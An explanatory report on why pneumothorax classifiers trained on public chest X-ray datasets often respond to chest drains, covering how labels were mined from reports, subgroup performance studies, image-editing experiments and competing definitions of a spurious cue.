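# Chest drains and other signs of treatment in medical images: spurious cue or wrong prediction target?

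## What is a chest drain doing in a dataset about collapsed lungs?

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air gets between the lung and the chest wall and the lung partly or fully collapses. Doctors usually look for it on a chest X-ray. One common treatment is a chest drain (also called a chest tube or intercostal drain), a tube put through the chest wall to let the air out. The tube shows on chest X-rays while it is in place.

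Since 2017 several hospitals have released large public collections of chest films, and researchers have used them to train image classifiers. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, and these give each film a score between 0 and 1 for "pneumothorax". They often respond to the drain as well as to the lung. Researchers still disagree about what kind of fault this is, and their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing how hospitals treat a collapsed lung and how the films ended up in the datasets.

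### The lung, the film and the tube

The pleura is a thin membrane with two layers, one covering the lung and the other lining the chest wall. The layers normally touch. In a pneumothorax, air gets between them through an injury, a medical procedure or a leak in the lung itself. *British Thoracic Society Guideline for pleural disease* (Roberts, Rahman and colleagues, 2022) calls a case "spontaneous" when neither an injury nor a procedure caused it. It reports that annual hospital admissions for such cases rose from 9.1 to 14.1 per 100,000 people over fifty years.

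A small pocket of air may go away by itself, but a large one can leave the patient short of breath. If the leak works as a one-way valve, each breath adds air that cannot get out, until the pressure squeezes the heart and the other lung. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, warn that an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal within hours.

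On an upright film, the edge of the lung appears as a thin white line, the pleural line, set in from the ribs. Outside that line, the film is dark and lacks lung markings, the fine branching shadows of the blood vessels. These signs are harder to see on portable films, according to *Demystifying the persistent pneumothorax*, a review of the imaging. Staff often X-ray very ill patients lying down, and then the only sign may be a "deep sulcus sign", an unusually deep, dark notch between the ribs and the diaphragm, as another review, *Spontaneous Pneumothorax*, notes. In a dataset where radiologists outlined each pneumothorax by hand, Kale and Bajwa found that the median outline covered only 0.8% of the image. A drain is usually easier to see. It appears as a bright line running into the chest, with gaps at the tube's side holes.

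Doctors treat some pneumothoraces with a chest drain, but they can also watch and wait or draw the air off with a needle. Inserting a drain is quick. At the South African trauma centre in *Optimal timing of chest radiograph following chest tube removal*, a doctor cuts the skin over the fifth gap between the ribs, works through the muscle with forceps and a finger, slides the tube into the pleural space and connects it to a bottle of saline. The saline lets air bubble out and keeps it from going back in.

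In *British Thoracic Society Clinical Statement on pleural procedures*, Asciak, Bedawi and colleagues advise taking a chest X-ray within a few hours of inserting the drain to check where the tube lies. Doctors consider removing the drain once the lung has fully re-expanded and air has stopped leaking. The South African centre takes an X-ray before removal to confirm the expansion, and most institutions take one a few hours afterwards, according to *Are Chest Radiographs Routinely Indicated After Chest Tubes Placed for Non-Surgical Reasons*, although several studies have found little benefit in X-rays after removal.

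So a single collapsed lung can leave several films in a hospital's archive. The film at diagnosis shows air and no drain. The film taken to check the drain after insertion shows the drain and perhaps some remaining air. The film just before removal shows the drain and, if the treatment worked, no air. The film after removal should show neither, unless the lung has collapsed again. In this report, a "drained film" is one with a visible drain, whether or not any air remains, and an "undrained film" is one without a visible drain.

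Drains also appear in patients who never had a pneumothorax. Asciak and colleagues list other reasons for a drain, including large collections of fluid around the lung, infection of the pleural space, bleeding after an injury, and operations on the lung, oesophagus or heart. The direction of the tube hints at its purpose, since air rises and fluid sinks. *Chest radiographs of cardiac devices (Part 1)* describes tubes for air as pointing up and forward and tubes for fluid as pointing down and back. A dataset that records only "drain" or "no drain" omits the tube's direction.

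### How a treated patient gets the label "pneumothorax"

To train a classifier, researchers need films that each come with a recorded answer, called a label. Having radiologists reread a hundred thousand films would be very expensive, so the people who built the first large datasets took the labels from reports that radiologists had already written for the wards.

Wang, Peng and colleagues did this at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in Maryland for *ChestX-ray8* (2017). They ran two text-mining tools over the "Findings" and "Impression" sections of each report to find the names of eight diseases. Hand-written rules about sentence structure then removed mentions that the radiologist had denied or hedged. For example, the rules find three denials in "clear of focal airspace disease, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion", where a cruder search might catch only the first.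 A film got the pneumothorax label if a mention of pneumothorax remained. The team later extended the collection to fourteen findings, and it became ChestX-ray14.

To check the method, Wang and colleagues applied it to another collection of reports that human annotators had already coded. For pneumothorax, 90% of its positive labels were correct and it found 82% of the positive reports, though the collection contained only 22 of them. This tested how well software can recover what a radiologist wrote. Nobody compared the labels with the films, so the check doesn't establish whether a film labeled positive shows a pneumothorax.

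A label mined from a radiology report can differ from what the image shows because the radiologist writes the report to answer a colleague's question. Oakden-Rayner (2019), in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, points out that reports omit findings everyone already knows about, as in the classic report that says only that nothing has changed since the previous film. Reports on treated patients can also mention a disease that the image no longer shows. If a radiologist writes that the drain for the patient's pneumothorax is in a good position, text mining can return "pneumothorax" even if the lung is fully expanded, because the sentence names the disease and does not deny it.

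Researchers had noticed such films by 2018. *Comparison of Deep Learning Approaches for Multi-Label Chest X-Ray Classification* (Baltruschat, Nickisch and colleagues, 2018) opens with four example films from ChestX-ray14, two of them labelled "pneumothorax". One of those two shows an acute case. The other shows a treated patient with a drain, and the researchers point out the drain in the caption.

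Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, then examined a sample of the films and found drains in 80% of those with the pneumothorax label. Often the lung did not look collapsed, probably because the treatment had worked, and the drain was the only sign of a pneumothorax. A later, larger count found drains in 63% of positive films (1,692 of 2,665) in the test portion of the dataset used in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026).

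Oakden-Rayner also estimated that the label was right 90% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time for undrained films. If four in five of the reviewed films had drains, as in the sample, the review must have counted the label as right on about 97.5% of the drained ones (0.8 × 0.975 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.9). Yet many drained films showed no collapse, so the review must have accepted a drained film as a pneumothorax more or less because of the drain. A clinician would also say that such a patient has a pneumothorax. Oakden-Rayner grants that the label is "technically true" of the patient, but asks what a model could learn from it except the appearance of chest tubes.

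Repeat films worsen the problem. The 43% of patients with more than one film account for 84% of the images in ChestX-ray14. Patients in intensive care may have a film every day, and successive images barely differ, so one patient with a drain can supply many near-copies of the same positive example.

A label stands in for the target, which is what the model is meant to predict. A film taken just before the drain comes out, with the lung fully expanded, may well be labelled "pneumothorax". If the target is "a pneumothorax is visible on this film" (the presence target), the correct answer is no. For a film taken shortly after insertion, with some air still around the lung, the correct answer for the presence target is yes. But the answer is no for the undrained target, "a pneumothorax is visible and no drain is in place". For the action target, "this patient has a pneumothorax that now needs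 a new clinical step", the answer depends on things like whether the drain is working.

### The datasets, and who marked the drains

Four datasets recur in this literature. They differ in how they define a positive film and in whether anyone has recorded the drains.

| Dataset | Films | Source of the pneumothorax label | Drain labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | 112,120 frontal films, 30,805 patients | Text mining of reports | Added later by a radiologist and by students, on positive films; by a model on negative films |
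| CheXpert | 224,316 films, 65,240 patients, Stanford Hospital | Text mining of reports | A general "Support Devices" label; students later marked drains on part of the set |
| SIIM-ACR | 12,047 films from ChestX-ray14 | Radiologists' outlines | None |
| CANDID-PTX | Frontal films of patients over 16, Dunedin Hospital, New Zealand | Manual outlines | Outlines of the drains, from the start |

For ChestX-ray14, a radiologist marked the presence or absence of a drain on 1,592 films. Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues (2023) added 3,543 more, called NEATX, in *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations*. Two co-authors, data science students without medical training, read annotation guides, marked the films separately and kept those where both were certain. NEATX covers only films with the pneumothorax label, but testing whether a drain misleads a model on a healthy lung requires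 films with a drain and no pneumothorax. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) therefore had to leave negative NIH films out of its drain analysis. Pedersen and colleagues used labels from a model trained on NEATX for the missing films, though that model makes errors too.

*CheXpert* (2019) describes fourteen labels that software extracted from reports, each marked positive, negative or uncertain. One label, "Support Devices", is far too broad to identify drains because it also covers pacemakers and other tubes. *Image Embedding and Model Ensembling for Automated Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2021) reports that 56.1% of the films are positive for support devices and 9.26% for pneumothorax. For *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), two data science students went through frontal CheXpert films until they had 300 that were positive for pneumothorax and showed a drain.

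Radiologists outlined each pneumothorax in the SIIM-ACR dataset, so a fully re-expanded lung has no outline. Kale and Bajwa turned to this dataset because ChestX-ray14 includes films taken after treatment. The outlines remove only part of that concern, although Kale and Bajwa hold that they remove it entirely. A drained patient with some air left is still a positive case, and the dataset has no field for the drain.

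CANDID-PTX is the most convenient of the four for studying drains. *Curation of the CANDID-PTX Dataset with Free-Text Reports* (Feng, Azzollini and colleagues, 2025) describes outlines of pneumothoraces, acute rib fractures and chest tubes, along with the anonymised reports. The dataset also preserves the order of each patient's films, so a researcher can tell the film at diagnosis from the follow-up. However, all the films come from a single hospital.

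### How researchers score a classifier

Prevalence is the share of cases that are positive. In ChestX-ray14, 5,302 of the 112,120 films are positive for pneumothorax, a prevalence of 4.7%. In SIIM-ACR, whose films come from the same archive, the prevalence is 22.2%. Prevalence depends on the collection of films, and a hospital ward will have its own.

The usual headline score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the model gives a random positive film a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. Pedersen and colleagues measured 0.839 for pneumothorax on ChestX-ray14, so the positive film scored higher about 84 times in 100. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, object that the AUROC hides the choice of threshold (the score above which the system raises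 an alarm) and the very different consequences of a missed case and a false alarm.

A model is well calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If it gives 100 films a probability of 0.3 each, about 30 should be positive. A model can rank films well and still be badly calibrated, and Pedersen and colleagues found that theirs was overconfident.

A group is a subset of cases defined by label and attribute together, such as "pneumothorax, no drain", which contains 973 films in their test data. Groups matter because a single AUROC is an average over the positive films, weighted by the number in each group. With 63% of the positives drained, a model that ranks a drained positive above a random negative 95% of the time, but an undrained positive only 60% of the time, would have a respectable overall AUROC of about 0.82 despite being not much better than guessing on patients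 without a drain.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) offers a starting point for both sides of the dispute. It describes the drain as a product of the healthcare process with no causal link to the diagnosis, and adds that patients with drains have already had treatment and so face much less risk. On one reading, the problem is that the model uses the drain as a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but that the model should not rely on. On the other, developers chose the wrong target, because they trained the model to predict "pneumothorax present" when clinicians wanted "untreated pneumothorax needing action".

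## Do models detect the drain instead of the disease?

Both readings start from the finding that pneumothorax classifiers usually do better on drained films than on undrained ones. Researchers have found this gap on several datasets and with several kinds of network, though a few systems show almost none. It is harder to tell how much of the gap comes from the drain itself, because drained and undrained films also differ in other ways.

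### The first measurements

The first figures came from an error audit in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. A radiologist reviewed the mistakes of a public copy of CheXNet, a widely used neural network trained on ChestX-ray14, and noticed many undrained pneumothoraces among the missed cases. The radiologist then marked every pneumothorax in the test set as drained or undrained. The AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for drained pneumothoraces and 0.77 for undrained ones. The team also clustered the positive films by the network's internal features, without using the drain labels. Drains appeared in 84% of the films in the cluster with few errors and in 17% of those in the cluster with many.

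The paper reports that 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a chest drain, which does not fit these AUROCs well. At 80%, the weighted average of the two groups' AUROCs would be 0.91, but the published value is 0.87. Pedersen and colleagues later counted 63%, which gives a closer average of 0.88.

*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* repeated the comparison with different training data and different annotators. The team trained networks on 4,000 to 24,000 CheXpert films, half of them positive, and built three test sets that shared the same 300 negatives without drains. Each set also had 300 positives, which all had drains in one set, all lacked them in another, and were evenly split in the third. With the largest training set, the AUROC was 0.85 for positives with drains and 0.77 for those without. On films from ChestX-ray14, which was not used for training, the AUROCs were 0.81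 and 0.66. More training data improved results for both groups but narrowed the CheXpert gap only from 0.10 to 0.08. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) also closely reproduced the 2019 result, using drain labels from a model trained on another hospital's reports.

The gap also appears on films that radiologists have reread, so text-mined labels are not its whole cause. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (Graf, Sitek and colleagues, 2020) reports that a model by Majkowska and colleagues (2020) had a 13.2% drop in sensitivity (the share of pneumothoraces it detects) on films without tubes. Graf and colleagues also ran CheXNet on a test set released by Majkowska and colleagues, whose labels a group of radiologists had agreed on. CheXNet scored 0.914 on films with tubes and 0.816 on films without.

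### Two recent studies that seem to disagree

In November 2025, Li, Dapamede and colleagues compared eight foundation models, large networks trained on broad collections of images for later use in many tasks, in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*. They mostly used linear probes, in which only a single linear layer on top of the fixed network learns the new task. They tested the models on 4,758 films from SIIM-ACR, half of them positive. They sorted the positive films by the area of the radiologists' outlines and looked closely at the smallest quarter. For small pneumothoraces with a drain, the eight probes had median scores between 0.84 and 0.97. Without a drain, the scores were between 0.44 and 0.58, which the paper describes as no better than random guessing.

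That description depends on what the scores measure. The paper's text calls them sensitivities, while the caption of one table calls them AUROCs. They are more likely sensitivities, because the study used five test folds and every score for the undrained group equals a whole number of films divided by 24, 25, 28, 29 or 32. Those five numbers add up to 138, the number of small undrained pneumothoraces in the data. So the probes found about half of these cases. A coin toss would also find half, but it would raise a false alarm on half of the healthy films too, which is very unlikely for probes with overall AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.96. Sensitivity therefore fell a lot, but the probes still performed better than chance. Fine-tuning, which adjusts the network as well as the final layer, raised the best sensitivity for the undrained group to 0.72.

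In August 2026, Pedersen and colleagues reported a much smaller gap. They used linear probes on MedCLIP, a network trained to match chest films with medical text. On ChestX-ray14, they measured an AUROC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. The gap is smaller partly because their figures cover pneumothoraces of every size, and because AUROC, unlike sensitivity, does not depend on a threshold.

The choice of negatives matters more. The 2019 audit compared both groups of positives with the same or nearly the same negatives, whereas Pedersen and colleagues split the negatives by drain as well. The published figures confirm this split. With shared negatives, group values of 0.840 and 0.812 would average to an overall AUROC of 0.830, but the paper reports 0.839. Every film within each of their groups has the same drain status, so a drain cannot help a model rank a positive film above a negative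 one. A model could therefore rely heavily on drains and still show almost no gap between the groups.

About half of the positive–negative pairs in that test set combine a drained film with an undrained one, and neither group figure covers them. To produce the overall 0.839, these mixed pairs must average about 0.85. That average could come from a model that is unaffected by drains and scores 0.85 whichever film has the drain, or from one that scores 0.90 when the drain is on the positive film and 0.74 when it is on the negative one. The two group figures could be the same in either case.

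The drain labels are also unreliable. The model that labelled the negative films marked 46% of them as drained, but the share is 11% in the SIIM-ACR sample that Li and colleagues used, which comes from the same archive. Many of the "drained" negatives therefore probably have no drain. Pedersen and colleagues also inspected five films labelled "no drain" and found drains in three. Such errors mix the groups and make them look more alike. Automatic drain labels remain common, and *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) and *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) both use them in their drain experiments.

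Pedersen and colleagues infer shortcut use from other evidence. They attached probes at 17 depths of the network and found that confidence in the positive films rose sharply only in the late layers. Earlier work had found the same pattern for small, localised artificial cues. The pattern is weak evidence that the network relies on drains, because the edge of a collapsed lung is also small and localised.

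*Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six CLIP-based networks without further training, by checking whether each film matched the phrase for pneumothorax better than the phrase for no findings. MedCLIP and four others did better on films with drains, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a measure that combines precision and sensitivity and corrects for prevalence. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, was no better than chance at finding pneumothorax in the study's main test set, so it had little performance to lose when drains were absent.

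### Systems that hold up without drains

The best counter-example is Annalise CXR, a commercial system trained to detect 124 findings on chest X-rays, including chest drains. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) tested it on 2,557 studies in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*. Three specialist chest radiologists labelled the studies with access to each patient's earlier and later images and any CT reports. The AUROC was 0.981 for simple pneumothorax and 0.997 for tension pneumothorax, in which the air pushes the centre of the chest towards the other side.

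Seah and colleagues had to show that the AUROC without drains was no more than 0.05 below the overall value. They did so for the 65 simple pneumothoraces without drains, and the AUROC for the 39 tension pneumothoraces without drains was slightly higher than the overall value. They attribute the result to training on many labelled findings. As circumstantial support, they note that the largest fall came in patients who were not upright, the only one of the four tested subgroups missing from the 124 training labels.

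The corresponding author's address is at annalise.ai, the company that makes the system, and the test films came from the same population as the training films. But Oakden-Rayner, who had found the problem in ChestX-ray14, is a co-author. An AUROC this high on undrained films is good evidence that a network can find a pneumothorax without help from a drain. It is weaker evidence about false alarms, because the team removed every drained study from this subgroup, including those without a pneumothorax. The test set held at least 169 drained studies without a pneumothorax, but the team did not analyze them as a separate subgroup.

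Graf and colleagues also reported a system with almost no gap. It combines three networks, one of which outlines the pneumothorax, and its AUROC was 0.960 with tubes and 0.948 without. Only 39 of the 195 positive films had no tube, so the margin of error on an AUROC near 0.95 is about 0.05 either way, as large as the gap they measured for Majkowska and colleagues' model.

| Study and model | Negatives used | Overall | Drained | Undrained |
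| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 audit, CheXNet copy | Shared by both groups | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Graf and colleagues, CheXNet | Shared by both groups | 0.895 | 0.914 | 0.816 |
| *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, CheXpert test | Undrained only | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Pedersen and colleagues, MedCLIP | Same drain status as the positives | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.812 |
| Graf and colleagues, own system | Shared by both groups | 0.958 | 0.960 | 0.948 |
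| Seah and colleagues, simple pneumothorax | Same drain status as the positives | 0.981 | Not reported | Less than 0.05 below overall |

### What else could lower the score on undrained films

A model relies on the drain if its score would change were the drain absent and everything else the same. A gap in performance between images with and without drains is not enough to show this. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, warn that comparing groups "cannot confirm shortcut learning", because the groups may differ in other ways.

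Wrong labels are one such difference, and they are a serious problem in ChestX-ray14. The 2019 audit gives a positive predictive value, the share of positives that are correct, of 0.90 for drained films and 0.60 for undrained ones. The lower value matches Oakden-Rayner's estimate of how often the label is right on undrained films, so these figures probably describe the labels and not the network's output. If two in five films labelled as undrained pneumothorax show no pneumothorax, even a perfect detector would rank those films above a random negative only half the time, so its AUROC could not exceed 0.80 (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5). The same calculation gives a ceiling of 0.95 for drained films. The audit measured AUROCs of 0.77 for undrained films and 0.94 for drained ones, so label errors alone could account for nearly all of the best-known gap in this literature.

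Label errors can't account for the later gaps. CheXNet still had a gap of 0.10 on the test set that radiologists had reread, compared with 0.17 in the audit. The two tests used different films and different copies of the network, so the change is only a rough guide to how much the label errors contributed.

Doctors tend to leave small pneumothoraces undrained, but undrained cases are not generally smaller than drained ones in two datasets, so size is unlikely to make them harder to see. In SIIM-ACR, undrained cases make up 23% of the smallest quarter of pneumothoraces and 29% of the largest. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* (Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues, 2022) describes a collection from a Munich hospital in which the undrained share is between 24% and 29% whether the gap between lung and chest wall is under 1 cm, 1 to 2 cm or over 2 cm.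 A likely reason is that many drained films show only the air left after treatment.

Undrained cases could be harder for reasons other than size, so human performance on them is a useful comparison. Rudolph and colleagues also tested CheXNet on 563 upright films from an emergency unit, with no drains or other foreign material, and it scored an AUROC of 0.719 for pneumothorax. Three trainee radiologists, with their readings combined, scored 0.964, and three trainee doctors from other specialties scored 0.837. The researchers acknowledge that clear cases may be over-represented in this collection, but that should have helped CheXNet too. The signs were visible on these films, but CheXNet detected them poorly.

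### Setting the drain against the disease

A more direct test is whether a model ranks films with an undrained pneumothorax above films with a drain but no pneumothorax. A model that relied only on the drain would rank every pair wrongly and score an AUROC of 0, while the score of a model that ignored drains would depend on how well it recognised a pneumothorax. Scoring small and large pneumothoraces separately keeps the small ones from lowering the score for the large ones.

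Rudolph and colleagues tested CheXNet on 6,258 chest X-rays of patients lying on their backs. Annotators had recorded the size of each pneumothorax and whether a drain was present, and 627 of the X-rays without a pneumothorax showed a drain.

| Size of pneumothorax | AUROC, undrained positives against drained negatives | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 1 cm | 0.593 | 0.542–0.644 |
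| 1 to 2 cm | 0.483 | 0.418–0.548 |
| Over 2 cm | 0.550 | 0.495–0.605 |

When the drains were on the positive films instead, the AUROC was between 0.801 and 0.875. Small size cannot explain an AUROC near 0.5 for pneumothoraces more than 2 cm deep. That result means that a drain on a film without a pneumothorax raised CheXNet's score about as much as a large pneumothorax on a film without a drain. It does not mean that CheXNet ignored the lung, because a pure drain detector would have an AUROC of 0.

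The comparison doesn't completely isolate the drain, because drained negatives often come from very ill patients, whose films may contain other tubes and diseases that raise the score. Some of these patients may also have a little air left that nobody can see on a film taken lying down, in which case a high score would be correct. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021) raise this possibility in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, which used films from the same hospital. Neither problem seems large enough to bring a detector of 2 cm pneumothoraces down to chance.

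### Locating the air

A classifier can get the right answer from anything on the X-ray that correlates with the label, such as a chest drain, but a model that must outline the pneumothorax is scored on whether it marks the right area. Comparing the outlining model's performance on drained and undrained cases is therefore a way to check whether undrained cases are simply harder.

Li and colleagues trained the same foundation models, and a ninth network from scratch, to outline pneumothoraces. They scored the outlines with the Dice coefficient, which runs from 0 for no overlap with the radiologists' outline to 1 for a perfect match. All nine did poorly on the smallest quarter of cases, but after fine-tuning, every one did slightly better on the undrained cases than on the drained ones. The network trained from scratch scored 0.308 without drains and 0.248 with them. When the same nine designs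 were used as classifiers, they found far more of the drained cases than the undrained ones. If the small undrained pneumothoraces had been harder to see, the models should have outlined them less accurately, so this comparison favours the drain as the cause of the gap in classification.

Rueckel and colleagues, who included employees of the manufacturer Siemens Healthineers, compared successive prototypes trained partly on outlines showing where the pneumothorax was. "Algorithm 1" was trained on 112,120 ChestX-ray14 films, with outlines for 47% of the positive ones. "Algorithm 2" was trained on 75,067 films, with the air outlined in every positive one. The test set had 3,062 films of patients lying down, 760 of them with a pneumothorax. Among patients with a pneumothorax on one side only, 75% had a drain, compared with 13% of patients without a pneumothorax.

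| Prototype | Overall AUROC | Drained positives | Undrained positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithm 1 | 0.726 | 0.767 | 0.601 |
| Algorithm 2 | 0.877 | 0.892 | 0.831 |

The AUROC for undrained cases rose by 0.23, nearly twice the rise for drained ones, so the undrained films did contain usable signs of disease. For pneumothoraces larger than 1 cm, a drain on the positive film no longer significantly affected Algorithm 2's performance. A bias remained for smaller ones, perhaps because the annotators could not outline the smallest cases, which left few of them in the training data. In the harder comparison, Algorithm 1 could not tell undrained positives from drained negatives, while Algorithm 2 did significantly better for pneumothoraces over 1 cm.

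Part of the improvement may have come from better labels and more varied films rather than from the outlines. Algorithm 2 also trained on films from other hospitals, a small share of them from the hospital that supplied the test set, and it did not use the positive labels mined from reports. Isolating the effect of the outlines would require training the same network on the same films with and without the outlines.

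### Editing the films

The cleanest test would change only one thing on an X-ray. Two teams have come close to this with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step.

*RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) edited chest films to remove the pneumothorax but keep the drain. The films came from CANDID-PTX, which has outlines of both. Only 1% of the films in that dataset show a drain without a pneumothorax, and the real test set contained 16 of them. The editing model was trained on 487,680 chest films and had learned that the two features occur together, so an ordinary instruction to remove the pneumothorax could also erase the drain. To prevent this, *RadEdit* used one mask to mark the pneumothorax as the area to redraw and another to mark the drain as an area to restore after every step. A filter then discarded poor edits, leaving 628 films.

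A classifier trained on CANDID-PTX was right on 93.3% of the real test films but only 17.9% of the edited ones. The team had removed the pneumothorax from every edited film, so the classifier reported a pneumothorax that had been removed about 82% of the time. To check whether leftover traces of the disease had misled it, the team tested a second network, trained on SIIM-ACR to classify films and also to outline pneumothoraces and drains. Its accuracy was 93.7% on the real films and 81.7% on the edited ones. Poor edits would have lowered that network's accuracy too, so they can explain only a small part of the first one's drop. This is strong evidence that the first classifier relied on the drain, at least when trained on data in which a drain almost always appears with a pneumothorax.

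Weng and colleagues used their program, FastDiME, to add drains to undrained films and remove them from drained ones, changing only a small region of each film. They trained three networks on ChestX-ray14 films chosen so that 100%, 75% or 50% of the positive films had drains. They then tested each network on a set with equal numbers of drained and undrained films in each class, before and after editing the films.

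| Drained share of positives in training | AUROC, test films with the same mix | AUROC, balanced test films | Mean change in score when a drain is added | Mean change when a drain is removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.98 | 0.65 | +0.22 | −0.04 |
| 75% | 0.87 | 0.73 | +0.10 | −0.01 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.71 | +0.02 | +0.01 |

The middle row is closest to the public datasets, where 60% to 80% of the positives have drains. A network trained on that mix scored films 0.10 higher, on average, after the program drew a drain on them. The effect almost disappeared when training removed the link between drain and label, as expected if the edit changes little else in the film.

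Removing a drain had a much smaller effect than adding one, even in the network trained with a drain on every positive film. The program may have left traces of the tube. Films with drains may also contain other features that predict the label, and these would remain after the tube was erased. Weng and colleagues also cannot rule out that the program sometimes alters the signs of disease along with the drain. To limit this, they trained the part of the program that recognises drains using only films of patients with disease, so that it could not learn to treat the disease as part of the drain.

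## What would make the drain a spurious cue?

Some classifiers give a film a higher score because it shows a drain. Whether that is a fault depends on what "spurious" means, and researchers use the word in several ways. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed 287 papers and sorted them by their reasons for objecting to a correlation. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal but arose by chance or from a third factor that drives both variables. Only 4% of the papers relied on that meaning. The other objections were that the correlation would not hold on new data (44% of papers), was irrelevant to the task (36%), did harm (28%), or was one a human would not use (18%). Some papers gave several reasons.

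For some cues, it hardly matters which meaning of "spurious" we choose. Bell and Wang describe a network meant to detect pneumonia on chest films from three hospitals. It learned to recognise a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Each hospital puts the token in a slightly different position, so the network could use it to predict how common the disease was. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) gives such tokens as its example of spurious features, which it calls "unrelated to a disease". A drain is harder to classify because it is related to the disease.

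### Cause and effect

The drain and the pleural line are both effects of a pneumothorax, but the drain takes more steps to appear on an X-ray. The lung collapses, a clinician recognises the collapse and chooses a drain rather than waiting or using a needle, and the tube shows on the next X-ray. The pleural line is the edge of the lung, which becomes visible when air separates the lung from the chest wall.

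This is awkward for the simplest causal definition, which calls a feature spurious if changing it would leave the label unchanged. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, gives the example of the review "the pizza was amazing". Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the review positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does not. If reviewers like pizza, the word "pizza" will predict a positive label without affecting it.

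Erasing the drain from a chest X-ray would not change the patient's lung, so the drain is spurious by this definition. The pleural line would be spurious too, because erasing it would not re-expand the lung. Every sign of disease on an X-ray is an effect of the patient's condition, so a definition that accepts only causes would exclude all the evidence radiologists use.

One solution is to treat the label as a reader's judgement of the film rather than as the disease itself. Eisenstein notes that one can often choose the direction of causation in this way, since an annotator has to read a text to label it. When radiologists outline the air on a film, as they did for SIIM-ACR, erasing the pleural line would change what they draw, and erasing the drain should not. The definition then separates the two features, but only because the radiologists were asked to mark air. The labels in ChestX-ray14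 come from ward reports, and a report may mention a pneumothorax only because the film shows a drain. Erasing that drain could change the report and so the label. The drain would then be spurious in SIIM-ACR but not in ChestX-ray14, although both sets of films come from the same archive.

Another option is to exempt features that the disease causes. In *Spawrious*, a set of test images for studying spurious correlations, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) define a non-causal feature as one that regularly accompanies a class although it "does not cause the appearance of the class (nor vice versa)". The words in brackets exempt the pleural line, but they also exempt the drain, because the patient has it as a result of the pneumothorax.

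The strongest causal argument for calling the drain a spurious cue is that it reflects an earlier time than the presence target does. A doctor inserted the drain because of the pneumothorax at diagnosis, while the presence target concerns air on the current film. Both the drain and any remaining air result from the earlier collapse, a third factor that makes them correlated. The drain also removes air, so its causal effect on the presence target is the opposite of the correlation that a classifier learns.

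A correlation produced by a third factor can still be useful. Bell and Wang's example is the phase of the moon, which affects both the tides and the brightness of the night. Someone who used brightness to predict the tides might do fairly well, even though it doesn't affect them, because the relationship is stable. The relationship between drains and pneumothorax is much less stable.

### Two hospitals with different habits

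In a pneumothorax, air separates the lung from the chest wall in the same way everywhere, but people decide whether to insert a drain, and hospitals differ in how readily they do so. *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-stable Learning Algorithms* (2019) represents data as a graph with arrows from causes to effects, and calls an arrow unstable if its strength, or the mechanism behind it, can vary between settings. One of its examples is a hospital's policy on admitting patients to intensive care. The arrow from pneumothorax to drain is unstable in the same way.

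Suppose two hospitals each take 1,000 chest films, 100 of which show a pneumothorax. Hospital A drains most cases, while Hospital B usually waits. Both also have a few patients with drains for other reasons.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drained films among the 100 with a pneumothorax | 80 | 20 |
| Drained films among the 900 without one | 18 | 18 |
| Share of drained films that show a pneumothorax | 82% (80 of 98) | 53% (20 of 38) |
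| Share of undrained films that show a pneumothorax | 2.2% (20 of 902) | 8.3% (80 of 962) |

A model trained at Hospital A that relied only on drains would detect 80% of the pneumothoraces there but 20% of those at Hospital B. It would also give an undrained film at Hospital B a 2% chance of pneumothorax when the true figure is 8%.

The pleural line is a more consistent cue than the drain across the two hospitals. If, at each hospital, the line is visible on 90 of the 100 films with a pneumothorax and something resembles it on 18 of the other 900, then 83% of the films with an apparent line show a pneumothorax.

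The timing of X-rays matters as well as the drainage rate. Suppose Hospital A starts taking one more film of each of its 80 drained patients, just before removing the drain, and that every lung has fully expanded by then. It now has 178 films with a drain, of which 80 show a pneumothorax, so the share falls from 82% to 45% although treatment has not changed. If text mining labels the 80 extra films "pneumothorax" because the reports mention the disease, the share of films with a drain that have a positive label rises to 90%. The extra films would then make the drain a weaker sign of visible air but a stronger predictor of the recorded label.

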